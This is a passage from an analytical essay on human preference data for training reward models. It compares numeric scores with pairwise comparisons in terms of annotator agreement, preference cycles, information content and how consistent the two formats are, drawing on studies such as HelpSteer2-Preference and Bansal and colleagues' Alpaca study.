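2. They dropped the pair if those three were still more than 2 points apart. For example, from −3, −1, 2 and 3 they would keep −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair would go. This removed 10 per cent of pairs.
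3. They averaged the three preferences and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. They left the pair out of training if the result was 0. For example, −1, −1 and 1 average about −0.33, which rounds to 0. This applied to 22 per cent of the remaining pairs.

That left 7,118 pairs. In the last example, two of three annotators preferred Response 1, so it would have won under Lv and colleagues' majority rule.

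To measure agreement, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The weighting squares the distance between two answers, so "much better" in opposite directions lowers kappa far more than "slightly better" in opposite directions. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, which is moderate. It rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the pairs with an average of 0 were removed.

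The filtering makes high agreement almost inevitable, so the figure of 0.878 is weak evidence that people find comparisons easy. If the three remaining preferences favour different responses but are within 2 points of one another, they must all be −1 or 1, because the scale has no 0. Their average is then 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, and step 4 removes the pair. So in every pair that survives, all the preferences that count favour the same response and can differ only in strength.

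The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how hard the task was. It measures agreement on the degree of preference as well as the direction, so agreement on the winner alone may have been higher. It is also close to the raw figure of 0.465 that Wang, Dong and colleagues report for helpfulness scores. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890, but this is also after filtering.

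Preferences mostly matched scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But the people who gave the preferences had just scored the same responses and may have wanted their choices to fit their scores, so we can't tell from this how well the two formats would match if different people used them.

When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that comparisons can separate responses that a five-level scale can't. This is probably at least partly right. A five-level scale is coarse, and annotators comparing responses also considered formatting and clarity, which may not have changed the helpfulness score.

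However, not all of the 45.5 per cent need reflect a real difference in quality. The rule about preferring the shorter response would make annotators agree on some pairs that they considered equal. Chance would add others. If three annotators saw no difference and picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, all three would pick the same response a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always pick the same one, and the first processing step would keep those three. It would be useful to know how often the preference survives with a fresh group of annotators. (The researchers also trained reward models on both kinds of data.)

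### What a comparison leaves out

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include a pair of responses to the question of what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Under plain forced choice, annotators would have to mark one of these wrong answers as "chosen", and the record would not show that it was wrong.

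For the safety part of the Llama 2 data, Meta also asked annotators whether each response was safe, and they labelled both responses unsafe in 35 per cent of pairs. Meta could not have identified these pairs from the comparisons alone. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed a pair if even one annotator said that neither response was valid.

An option like "both are bad" is an absolute judgement, so it can drift as scores do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". They included only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the fourteen pairs of models that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger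 model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

Individual voters became harsher too, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the rise. Harder prompts can't either, because the rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. They think people came to expect more as models in general improved. This is good evidence that, at least among public voters, judgements of which response is better are steadier over time than judgements of whether either is good enough.

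A plain comparison also doesn't show how much better one response is than the other, unless developers ask for a degree of preference. Each comparison covers only one prompt, so reward models trained on comparisons aren't calibrated across prompts. Hou and colleagues found that their reward model's scores varied widely between tasks.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

An annotator who compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle leaves no best response. It also breaks the usual expectation that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A should be better than C.

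Cycles can arise without any carelessness. Suppose a model produces three new answers to "Why is the sea salty?", called X, Y and Z, which rank differently on three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Brevity | Z | X | Y |

Pairwise preferences can form a cycle even when every choice follows the same sensible rule. For example, an annotator might prefer whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. If X beats Y on accuracy and brevity, Y beats Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and brevity, the annotator will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds test data in a similar way, from responses that each beat another on a different quality.

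The same table shows how a group can produce a cycle even if none of its members would. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about brevity. Each has a consistent ranking, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is called a Condorcet cycle. If three annotators ranked three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. With more responses there are more ways for a cycle to form, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives bounds on the probability for different numbers of annotators and responses.

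A single AI judge can behave like such a group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some cycles in language models' choices this way. The model follows different consistent orderings on different occasions, and the cycle appears when researchers pool the answers. In tests for *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a small Llama 3 model gave intransitive preferences in 10.8 per cent of cases when it judged overall quality.

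One annotator's scores can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order, but scoring doesn't make the annotator's preferences more consistent. To score X, Y and Z, the annotator has to decide how much weight to give accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the conflict between these qualities isn't visible in the final scores.

Cycles are a problem for training because the Bradley–Terry model gives each response one hidden value, and no three values can make X higher than Y, Y higher than Z and Z higher than X. Hou and colleagues removed cyclic preferences from their data, while Wen and colleagues wrote an algorithm to resolve them. Removing cyclic preferences discards careless answers, but it may also discard real disagreement about what makes a response good. Cycles can't occur in datasets with only two responses per prompt, such as HelpSteer2-Preference, so the lack of cycles in those datasets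 doesn't show that annotators' preferences are transitive.

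## How much information a score and a comparison carry

Scoring two responses shows which one an annotator prefers and by how much, while comparing them shows only which one is preferred. But scores also contain errors that comparisons avoid, partly because some annotators are stricter than others. Which format gives better data depends on the size of these errors and on what the developer wants to learn.

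### A simple model of annotators' errors

Suppose each response has a true quality, and an annotator's score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + annotator offset + random error

The offset is the same for everything an annotator scores. The random error differs each time, for instance because the annotator misread a sentence. Now suppose response A to the sea-salt question is truly one point better than response B. If one annotator scores both, the offset is in both scores and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

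A's score − B's score = 1 + (error on A − error on B)

If two annotators score one response each, their offsets stay in:

A's score − B's score = 1 + (first offset − second offset) + (error on A − error on B)

If all offsets and errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance of the noise is the sum of their variances (squared standard deviations). With two annotators there are two offsets and two errors, so the noise has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. B gets the higher score whenever the noise is below −1, which happens 31 per cent of the time. With one annotator only the two errors remain, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and the order is wrong 24 per cent of the time.

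In a direct comparison, the annotator makes a single judgement about the difference. If the error on that judgement has a standard deviation of 1, the annotator picks B 16 per cent of the time. Larger gaps are easier to get right in every format:

| How annotators judge | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators score one response each | 31% wrong | 16% | 7% |
| One annotator scores both | 24% wrong | 8% | 2% |
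| One annotator compares directly | 16% wrong | 2% | 0.1% |

(These figures ignore rounding. With whole-number scores from one annotator, about a fifth of pairs with a gap of 1 would tie.)

Cancelling the offset reduces the error rate from 31 to 24 per cent. The further reduction to 16 per cent depends entirely on the assumption that comparing has a smaller error. If annotators compared by silently scoring both responses and subtracting, the error would have a standard deviation of 1.41 and they would still be wrong 24 per cent of the time. For the error to be smaller, comparing has to make the judgement itself more precise, perhaps because a missing step is easier to notice next to an answer that includes it. Misjudging both responses in the same way can't explain the further reduction, because such errors also cancel when one annotator scores both.

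If the assumption holds, a developer would need several scores to match one comparison. Getting down to 16 per cent by averaging scores would take two annotators who each score both responses, or eight who each score one.

The units here differ from those of the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of 1 here gives the better response 84 wins out of 100, compared with 73 in that model, whose formula corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of about 1.8.

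### Counting the information in bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries 1 bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two responses can therefore carry at most 1 bit. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values and can carry at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Adding "equal" as a third option in a comparison raises the maximum to 1.58 bits, and using four grades of preference instead raises it to 2 bits.

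A score carries the most information when annotators use all eleven values equally often. Suppose 20 per cent of responses get a 6, 30 per cent a 7, 30 per cent an 8 and 20 per cent a 9. Each score then carries just under 2 bits on average, because it was already certain to be between 6 and 9.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured this bunching in three AI judges, which scored about 15,400 responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five. Their scores carried 3.2 to 3.6 bits of information out of a possible 6.7, the same as 9 to 12 equally used levels. On a scale from 1 to 5, their scores carried about 2 bits, the same as three to four levels. The longer scale therefore added only about 1.5 bits, despite having twenty times as many levels.

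Noise reduces the figure further, because some of what a score carries is information about the annotator. An annotator who scores everything two points too high adds variety to a dataset's scores without telling us more about the responses. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, an unrounded score carries this much information about quality:

bits = ½ × log₂(1 + variance of quality / variance of noise)

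Suppose the true quality of responses has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points) and the noise has a variance of 2, as before. A score then carries roughly 0.8 bits of information about the response, less than a quarter of the 3.46-bit maximum.

The same assumptions let us compare what a developer learns about the gap between two responses:

| What the developer keeps | Bits about the true gap |
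|---|---|
| Both scores from one annotator, including the difference | 1.16 |
| Only which of those two scores is higher | 0.54 |
| One direct comparison | 0.65 |

Scoring two responses gives more information than comparing them directly if the developer uses the difference between the scores. Many developers convert the scores to wins and losses, in which case a direct comparison would have been better.

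How much a rating reveals also depends on the quality of the item being rated. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) treats a rating as showing only which interval contains a customer's true valuation. A rating is most informative when the valuation is near the boundary between two categories, because customers then split between them. When the valuation is far above or below all the boundaries, nearly every customer gives the same rating. Under this model, a like-or-dislike rating of an item right on the boundary yields about 64 per cent of the information in the exact valuation, compared with 13 per cent for an item two standard deviations away.

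A comparison is like a two-point rating of the gap in quality between two responses, because it records only which one the annotator prefers. Annotators almost always prefer an excellent response to a terrible one, so their choice reveals little about the size of the gap. Choices between responses of similar quality give more information about its size, although annotators get them wrong more often.

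### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. A comparison is a new judgement with its own error, so the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data can't add information to it, doesn't apply. If people did derive comparisons from scores, the rule would mean that comparisons could never carry more information than scores.

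They tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs, and then converted the numbers into pairs. Five tasks had right answers. These are the revised figures that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) give in a longer version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

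| Task | Wrong order from numbers | Wrong order from comparisons | Median time, numbers | Median time, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 17% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 29% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Age from photographs | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
| Distance between cities | 20% | 17% | 144 s | 84 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 42% | 40% | 525 s | 316 s |

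Comparing was more accurate than scoring in all five tasks, though the difference was small for spelling. It was also faster, but workers who compared saw the questions in pairs and probably gave fewer answers, which would explain some of the time saved.

These tasks are fairly unlike judging chatbot responses. The most similar was judging advertising taglines, which had no right answer, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. They disagreed slightly more when comparing (44 per cent) than when scoring (42 per cent), though the 2014 version reported 29 and 31 per cent respectively. The workers also had no detailed anchors for their scores, and having them might have made the scores more accurate.

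Shah and colleagues then asked which format gives better estimates of quality after many judgements. In their model, each score is the item's true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison depends on the true difference plus an error with standard deviation σ_o. Annotators make n judgements, spread evenly over d items or over all pairs of items. For the best possible method of estimation, the worst-case average squared error per item is:

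- scoring: σ_c² × d/n
- comparing: between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ is at most ¼ and shrinks as the possible quality gaps grow relative to the noise. Both results contain the factor d/n, so once there are enough judgements, the choice of format depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on how many items or judgements there are.

However, the theorem leaves most practical cases undecided. Even with κ at its maximum, it guarantees that comparing is better only if σ_c is at least about nine times σ_o, and that scoring is better only if σ_c is below about 1.4 per cent of σ_o. Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

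For items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives the boundary as σ_c ≈ 0.89σ_o, so with equal noise each comparison would carry slightly more information than each score. But an annotator reads two items to make one comparison. If scoring both items took the same effort, comparing them would be more informative only if σ_c were more than about 1.25σ_o. Neither figure includes annotator offsets, which would make scores worse.

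The experiments gave similar results when the researchers pooled the answers of five workers per format. For distances, the estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of those from numbers (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also had lower error for piano notes, but numbers had slightly lower error for spelling, where the two formats were almost equally noisy. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks.

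Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This is good advice, but harder to follow for chatbot responses, whose quality is often unknown. A developer could plant errors of different severity in good responses and see which format helps raters detect them more reliably.

### When annotators use the scale in unknown ways

Annotators can distort a scale in worse ways than a constant offset, for instance by using only part of it. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) allows each reviewer any distortion that still gives better items higher scores. Many researchers believed that only each reviewer's ranking was useful in this situation.

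Wang and Shah's basic case has two items and two reviewers, who each score one item chosen at random. Neither reviewer ranks anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score might seem better, but it can also be right only half the time. Suppose response A is worth 7 and response B is worth 5, and that a strict annotator reports these values while a lenient one adds 3 points:

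| Lenient annotator scores | A's score | B's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | A, by 5 points |
| B | 7 | 8 | B, by 1 point |

Here the response scored by the lenient annotator always gets the higher score. But the gap is larger when that response is also the better one, because the leniency and the true difference add up instead of offsetting each other. Wang and Shah's method uses this by picking the higher-scored response with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). In the table, it picks A 92 per cent of the time in the first row and 25 per cent in the second, so it is right 58 per cent of the time overall.

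This method provably beats guessing for every possible distortion, and no method without a random element can do so. Averaging scores from many reviewers doesn't give the same guarantee. The idea extends to ranking more than two items, where a method using scores can beat every method that uses only the reviewers' rankings, if all true rankings are equally likely beforehand.

Despite its guarantee, the robust method can be less accurate than picking the higher score. If both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, picking the higher score would always be right, but the robust method was right only about 62 per cent of the time in Wang and Shah's simulation. When one reviewer scored items worth between 0 and 1 a full point too high, the robust method was right about 55 per cent of the time.

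Wang and Shah also limit the result to careful work such as reviewing papers. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster than scoring. Annotation can resemble either kind of work, so the result may hold for some datasets and not others.

For preference data, a simpler remedy is to have one annotator score both responses. Even if that annotator uses the scale unusually, the two responses stay in the right order as long as better responses get higher scores. Correcting the scores afterwards is riskier. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who found that adjusting for differences between reviewers was generally "significantly harmful". When each reviewer gives only a few scores, estimates of how they use the scale are very noisy.

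### The case for recording how much better

So far the question has been how well each format measures quality. Whitfill and Slocum object that comparisons would be the wrong data even if annotators made no mistakes. Their argument goes like this:

1. A developer wants the best model overall, and one candidate may be better on some prompts and worse on others.
2. Which candidate is better overall depends on how much each of these differences matters.
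3. A comparison between two responses to the same prompt records which is better, but not how much the difference matters.
4. Two developers could therefore record exactly the same comparisons and still want different models. A method that sees only comparisons would give both the same model, so it would fail at least one of them.
5. Ordinary rating scales don't solve the problem, because their steps need not have equal value.

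For example, suppose model X gives a safe dose for a painkiller and a clumsy answer about sea salt, while model Y explains sea salt very well but gives a dangerous dose. Each model wins one comparison. A developer who cares about safety would want X, but couldn't tell that from the comparisons.

Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a model's results on 100 test examples while they trained it with DPO. The average result improved, but the model ended up worse on 27 per cent of the examples.

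The fourth step is the core of their proof, and it is sound. It shows that no method can be right for every set of preferences and every choice of models, which is much weaker than showing that comparisons usually lead to the wrong model. If the same model wins nearly every prompt, comparisons will normally be enough.

The proof also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. An annotator who chose which of two improvements matters more would supply some of the missing information without giving a number. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as another way to measure strength of preference.

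The last step is right about exact values but less convincing about rough ones. If the dangerous dose gets a 1 and the safe dose an 8, while the two sea-salt answers get a 7 and an 8, the scores correctly show which pair differs more, even if the intervals between scores are unequal. The bigger problem is that guidelines usually ask raters to judge how good a response is for its prompt, so a completely wrong answer about sea salt might also get a 1, although it would do far less harm.

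Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the choice between models unchanged. Scoring standards can therefore differ between prompts, as long as they only shift the scores. A developer needs the gaps between scores to be comparable across prompts, but not the scores themselves.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that repeated comparisons by one person could reveal how strongly that person prefers one response to another. But this doesn't work when a developer pools comparisons from different people. Suppose seven users slightly prefer A, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one prefers B by the full 1.0. B benefits the group more in total, but with moderate noise in users' choices (β = 5 in the paper's model), A would still win about 55 per cent of comparisons. The user who prefers B already chooses it almost every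 time, so an even stronger preference would barely raise B's share.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if each user provides one comparison. At this noise level, every method can in the worst case end up with only about 40 per cent of the best achievable average benefit. Scores could avoid this only if a point meant the same to every user, which is exactly what differences between annotators make doubtful. (Whitfill and Slocum set this problem aside and consider only the developer's preferences.)

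### Asking what a better response is worth

In Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay method, annotators state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The method is meant to give a scale with equal steps, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one, at least for small sums. The amounts should therefore be comparable across prompts.

Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgements and said that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better response. In one example, the prompt asks about common data structures in programming, and one response lists several while the other consists only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The better response got a value of 6.34. In another example, a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" got 0.13. These amounts seem sensible,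 but scores from 0 to 10 might have shown much the same.

The best direct test used pairs of artificial "models" that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. A method that used how much annotators preferred one response to the other picked the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and a method that used only which response they chose did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the first was right 92 per cent of the time and the second 33 per cent.

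This is decent evidence that the amounts capture something that choices miss. However, the same annotators gave the amounts and the overall preferences, so they may have decided their preferences by adding up their own numbers. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Choices alone did fairly well, even in a test designed around trade-offs.

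The amounts also fall short of the theory. Nobody paid anything, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments usually don't differ much. Some annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money, and the dataset mixes both kinds of number. Annotators agreed only about 67 per cent of the time on a small set of shared examples.

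The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make annotators comparable. This corrects for people who name large sums for everything, but it also removes real differences if one annotator saw more important prompts. A more basic problem is that annotators are pricing answers to other people's questions, so someone who has no use for a painkiller might pay very little for an answer that gives the right dose.

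Whitfill and Slocum cite the overall distribution of the amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it is more sharply peaked than the logistic curve they say the model implies. This evidence is weak because the model assumes a logistic error in each comparison but nothing about how the true gaps are distributed across a dataset.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another way to make different prompts comparable is to compare their responses directly. An annotator might see an answer about sea salt next to an answer about painkillers and say which better answers its own prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the theory of reward models does not require both responses to come from the same prompt.

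Comparisons within prompts don't connect responses to different prompts. Shah and colleagues assume that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other, because otherwise the data can't determine the items' relative quality. Comparing responses across prompts provides these connections.

Comparisons can also sometimes show which of two gaps in quality is larger. Suppose annotators rank the safe dose first, then the good sea-salt answer, then the poor sea-salt answer, and the dangerous dose last. Both sea-salt answers lie between the two doses, so on a common scale the gap between the doses must be larger than the gap between the sea-salt answers. With many interleaved responses, a developer could learn a lot about relative distances without asking for scores. But if the order were safe dose, good sea-salt answer, dangerous dose, poor sea-salt answer, neither gap would contain the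 other, and we couldn't tell which was larger.

Sun and colleagues argue that annotators label pairs more accurately when the two responses answer different prompts. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often similar, whereas responses to different prompts also differ because some prompts are easier to answer well. The gap in quality is therefore larger on average, and annotators make fewer mistakes on larger gaps. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 1 in the units of the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would label about 67 per cent of pairs correctly. Doubling the standard deviation would raise this to 78 per cent.

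Cross-prompt comparisons are provably at least as accurate on average as comparisons between responses to the same prompt, under two main conditions. The quality of responses to each prompt must follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, and annotators' accuracy must rise with the difference in quality between the two responses, but more slowly as the difference grows.

More correct labels don't necessarily provide more information, since a choice between two very unequal responses reveals little about how far apart they are in quality. Sun and colleagues conclude from another part of their analysis that developers should compare responses of fairly similar quality if they want to recover these distances. They are less worried about distances than Whitfill and Slocum, because a reward model needs only the right order to pick the best of several responses. But the order isn't enough to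 decide which prompts a model should get right when it can't get them all right.

In experiments with two datasets and six language models, reward models trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts picked better responses than those trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it largely disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten.

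However, these experiments used simulated annotators. An existing reward model gave every response a number, and the researchers added errors to the resulting choices. The simulated annotators therefore had a common scale for all prompts, so the experiments can't show whether human annotators do. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that cross-prompt comparisons make sense if human judgements come from a single scale of value, and that they may work badly if this value changes abruptly between prompts.

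The instructions would also have to define "better". If annotators judge how well each response answers its own prompt, a perfect limerick and a perfect answer about a medicine will tie, and the comparison won't show that the answer about the medicine matters more. If they judge how much good each response does, they need to know who asked and why, which they often can't learn from the prompt.

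## How consistent annotators are in each format

Annotator consistency can mean three things: different annotators agree with one another, the same annotator gives the same judgement again later, or scoring and comparing put the same two responses in the same order. Annotators can be consistent in one sense but not another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both could repeat their own judgements perfectly and still disagree with each other.

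Agreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of the quality of their work. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which tests a way of scoring translations, notes that annotators with different scoring strategies agree less even if they do the task equally well. Annotators who always preferred the longer response would agree perfectly, whether or not it was better.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose one annotator gives the five sea-salt responses 8, 7, 7, 5 and 5, and a stricter one gives them 7, 6, 6, 4 and 4. How well they agree depends on the measure:

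| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average difference between scores | 1 point |
| Identical scores | 0% |
| Kappa, counting only exact matches | −0.09 |
| Rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders) | 1 |
| Same result after converting scores into pairs | 100% |

The two annotators' scores differ only by a constant offset, so they rank the responses in the same order. Their agreement is therefore perfect when measured by rank order but zero when measured by exact matches.

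Each measure also depends on things other than how careful the annotators are. The average difference between two annotators' scores depends on how much of the scale they use. On a scale from 1 to 7, two annotators who picked scores at random would differ by 2.29 points on average. If they picked at random from only 5, 6 and 7, they would differ by 0.89 points and seem much more consistent, even though they were still scoring without reading the responses.

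Percentage agreement depends on how many answers annotators can choose from and how evenly they use them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the distribution of human scores in SummEval, a dataset of summaries. For factual consistency, 89 per cent of scores were 5 out of 5, so two annotators scoring at random in those proportions would match about 80 per cent of the time. For relevance, where scores were more spread out, random scoring in the observed proportions would produce a match only 32 per cent of the time. Counting near misses as agreement also raises the percentage. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, two annotators' scores from 1 to 5 were identical or one point apart in 84 per cent of cases, but evenly distributed random scores would be that close 52 per cent of the time.

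Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can be very low when almost every item gets the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether 400 requests were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same request. They agreed on 97.75 per cent of the requests, yet kappa works out at about −0.01, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. On another question, both accepted all 400 items, but kappa was undefined because its formula divides by the disagreement expected by chance, which was zero.

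We can't tell which format is more consistent by comparing the average difference between annotators' scores with the percentage of comparisons on which they agree. Kappas from different tasks are only slightly easier to compare, since they depend on how varied the responses are. The fairest method is to convert the scores into pairwise preferences and calculate the same measure for both formats on the same pairs of responses.

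Annotators who score responses can agree very closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. This kind of correlation isn't lowered when one person consistently scores higher than another, but a measure that counts such differences as disagreement was 0.996. That figure is for the average of all nine annotators' scores, and corresponds to roughly 0.97 for a single annotator. High correlations are easier to get when responses range from terrible to excellent, so people may agree much less when they score several similar answers to one prompt.

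### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison of the two formats in 2023. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and averaged under 50 words. For the human part of the study, 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of responses. Half scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other half compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Four workers judged each response and each pair, which gave 4,000 scores and 2,000 comparisons.

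To measure agreement between annotators, the researchers compared the fourth worker's judgement with the combined judgement of the other three. For scores, the fourth worker differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. For comparisons, the fourth worker agreed with the majority answer 62.7 per cent of the time. If only one of the two answers was "equal", it counted as half an agreement.

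Both figures are less impressive than they look. About 80 per cent of the responses scored above 4, and even random scores within such a narrow range would be fairly close to each other. GPT-3.5 differed from the human average by only 0.9 points, perhaps because it mostly gave 5s and 6s and rarely a 7. In the comparisons, workers who answered at random would agree about 55 per cent of the time under the half-credit rule, if they chose each answer as often as it appears in the combined judgements.

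The headline result is about agreement between the formats. Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into wins and ties and checked them against the comparisons. These are the human results, as percentages of the 500 pairs:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal scores** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Response 1 scored higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
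| **Response 2 scored higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6 per cent of pairs. In 45.0 per cent, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2 per cent the formats picked opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues report that the formats disagree about 60 per cent of the time and describe the preferences as contradictory, but most of these disagreements are mild because they involve a tie in one format.

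Some of the mismatched ties probably come from the study's design. The tie button in the comparison task read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", while nothing discouraged workers from giving two responses the same score. Scoring produced ties in 40.8 per cent of pairs, and comparing produced them in 30.9 per cent. Rounding may have added more, since averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6. A tie in one format does less harm than a reversal because developers usually leave tied pairs out of training, which loses some data but doesn't teach the model the wrong preference.

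This makes the headline figure less alarming, but it doesn't show that the annotators were reliable. Where both formats produced a winner, it was the same response only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kappa for the whole table is about 0.11. Random answers in the same proportions would have been inconsistent in 67 per cent of pairs, not much more than the 59.4 per cent that Bansal and colleagues observed. The two formats rarely produced opposite winners, mainly because so many pairs were tied in at least one of them.

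It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the format, because different people scored and compared, and they might have disagreed even if they had all done the same task. Under the half-credit rule, agreement between the formats is 63.1 per cent, almost the same as the 62.7 per cent between workers who all compared. This suggests that changing the format made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because the cross-format figure compares two groups of three, whose combined judgements should be less noisy than one worker's. If both formats measured exactly the same thing, we might expect the groups to agree somewhat more than they did.

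A similar pattern appears when two people use the same format. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had annotators compare research ideas, with the option to declare a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44.0 per cent of the time and chose opposite ideas 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 46 per cent, one declared a tie and the other chose an idea. These proportions are close to those between formats in the Alpaca data, although comparing research ideas is a rather different task.

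The two formats disagreed more often when the responses were close in quality, a pattern that random errors alone would produce. The average score gap between the responses was 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners.

### Why the formats might favour different responses

Bansal and colleagues think that annotators pay attention to different qualities in each format. They asked workers to explain their judgements of 50 pairs. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question with strict rules about its length and the names in it, and neither response followed all of them. The scorers gave Response 1 two 4s and a 5 because it followed some of the rules, and gave Response 2 two 2s and a 1. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred Response 2, one because it was more of a riddle and made Response 1 seem boring.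 The scorers apparently judged each response against the instructions, while the people comparing them focused more on how the two differed.

This is plausible, but the examples are weak evidence for it. In one, the comparison would have matched the scores if one person had voted differently. In another, the scores were 6, 7 and 5 for one response and 7, 6 and 7 for the other, so chance could easily account for the difference. The direction of the effect isn't clear either. According to the paper's summary, annotators favoured dense responses when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, but in the fill-in-the-blank example, the annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one.

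The researchers also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both responses and scored each from 1 to 7. They converted these scores into wins and ties and compared them with the scores given to responses shown one at a time. The results were inconsistent in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons, almost the same as before. Since annotators gave numbers in both cases, the form of the answer can't be the cause of the inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people focus on different qualities when they see two responses.

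However, the test has no baseline for how often two rounds of scoring one response at a time would disagree. They would also disagree on many pairs, so without that baseline we can't tell whether the second response on the screen had any effect. The 58 per cent figure also includes mismatched ties as inconsistent, so it may include few reversals.

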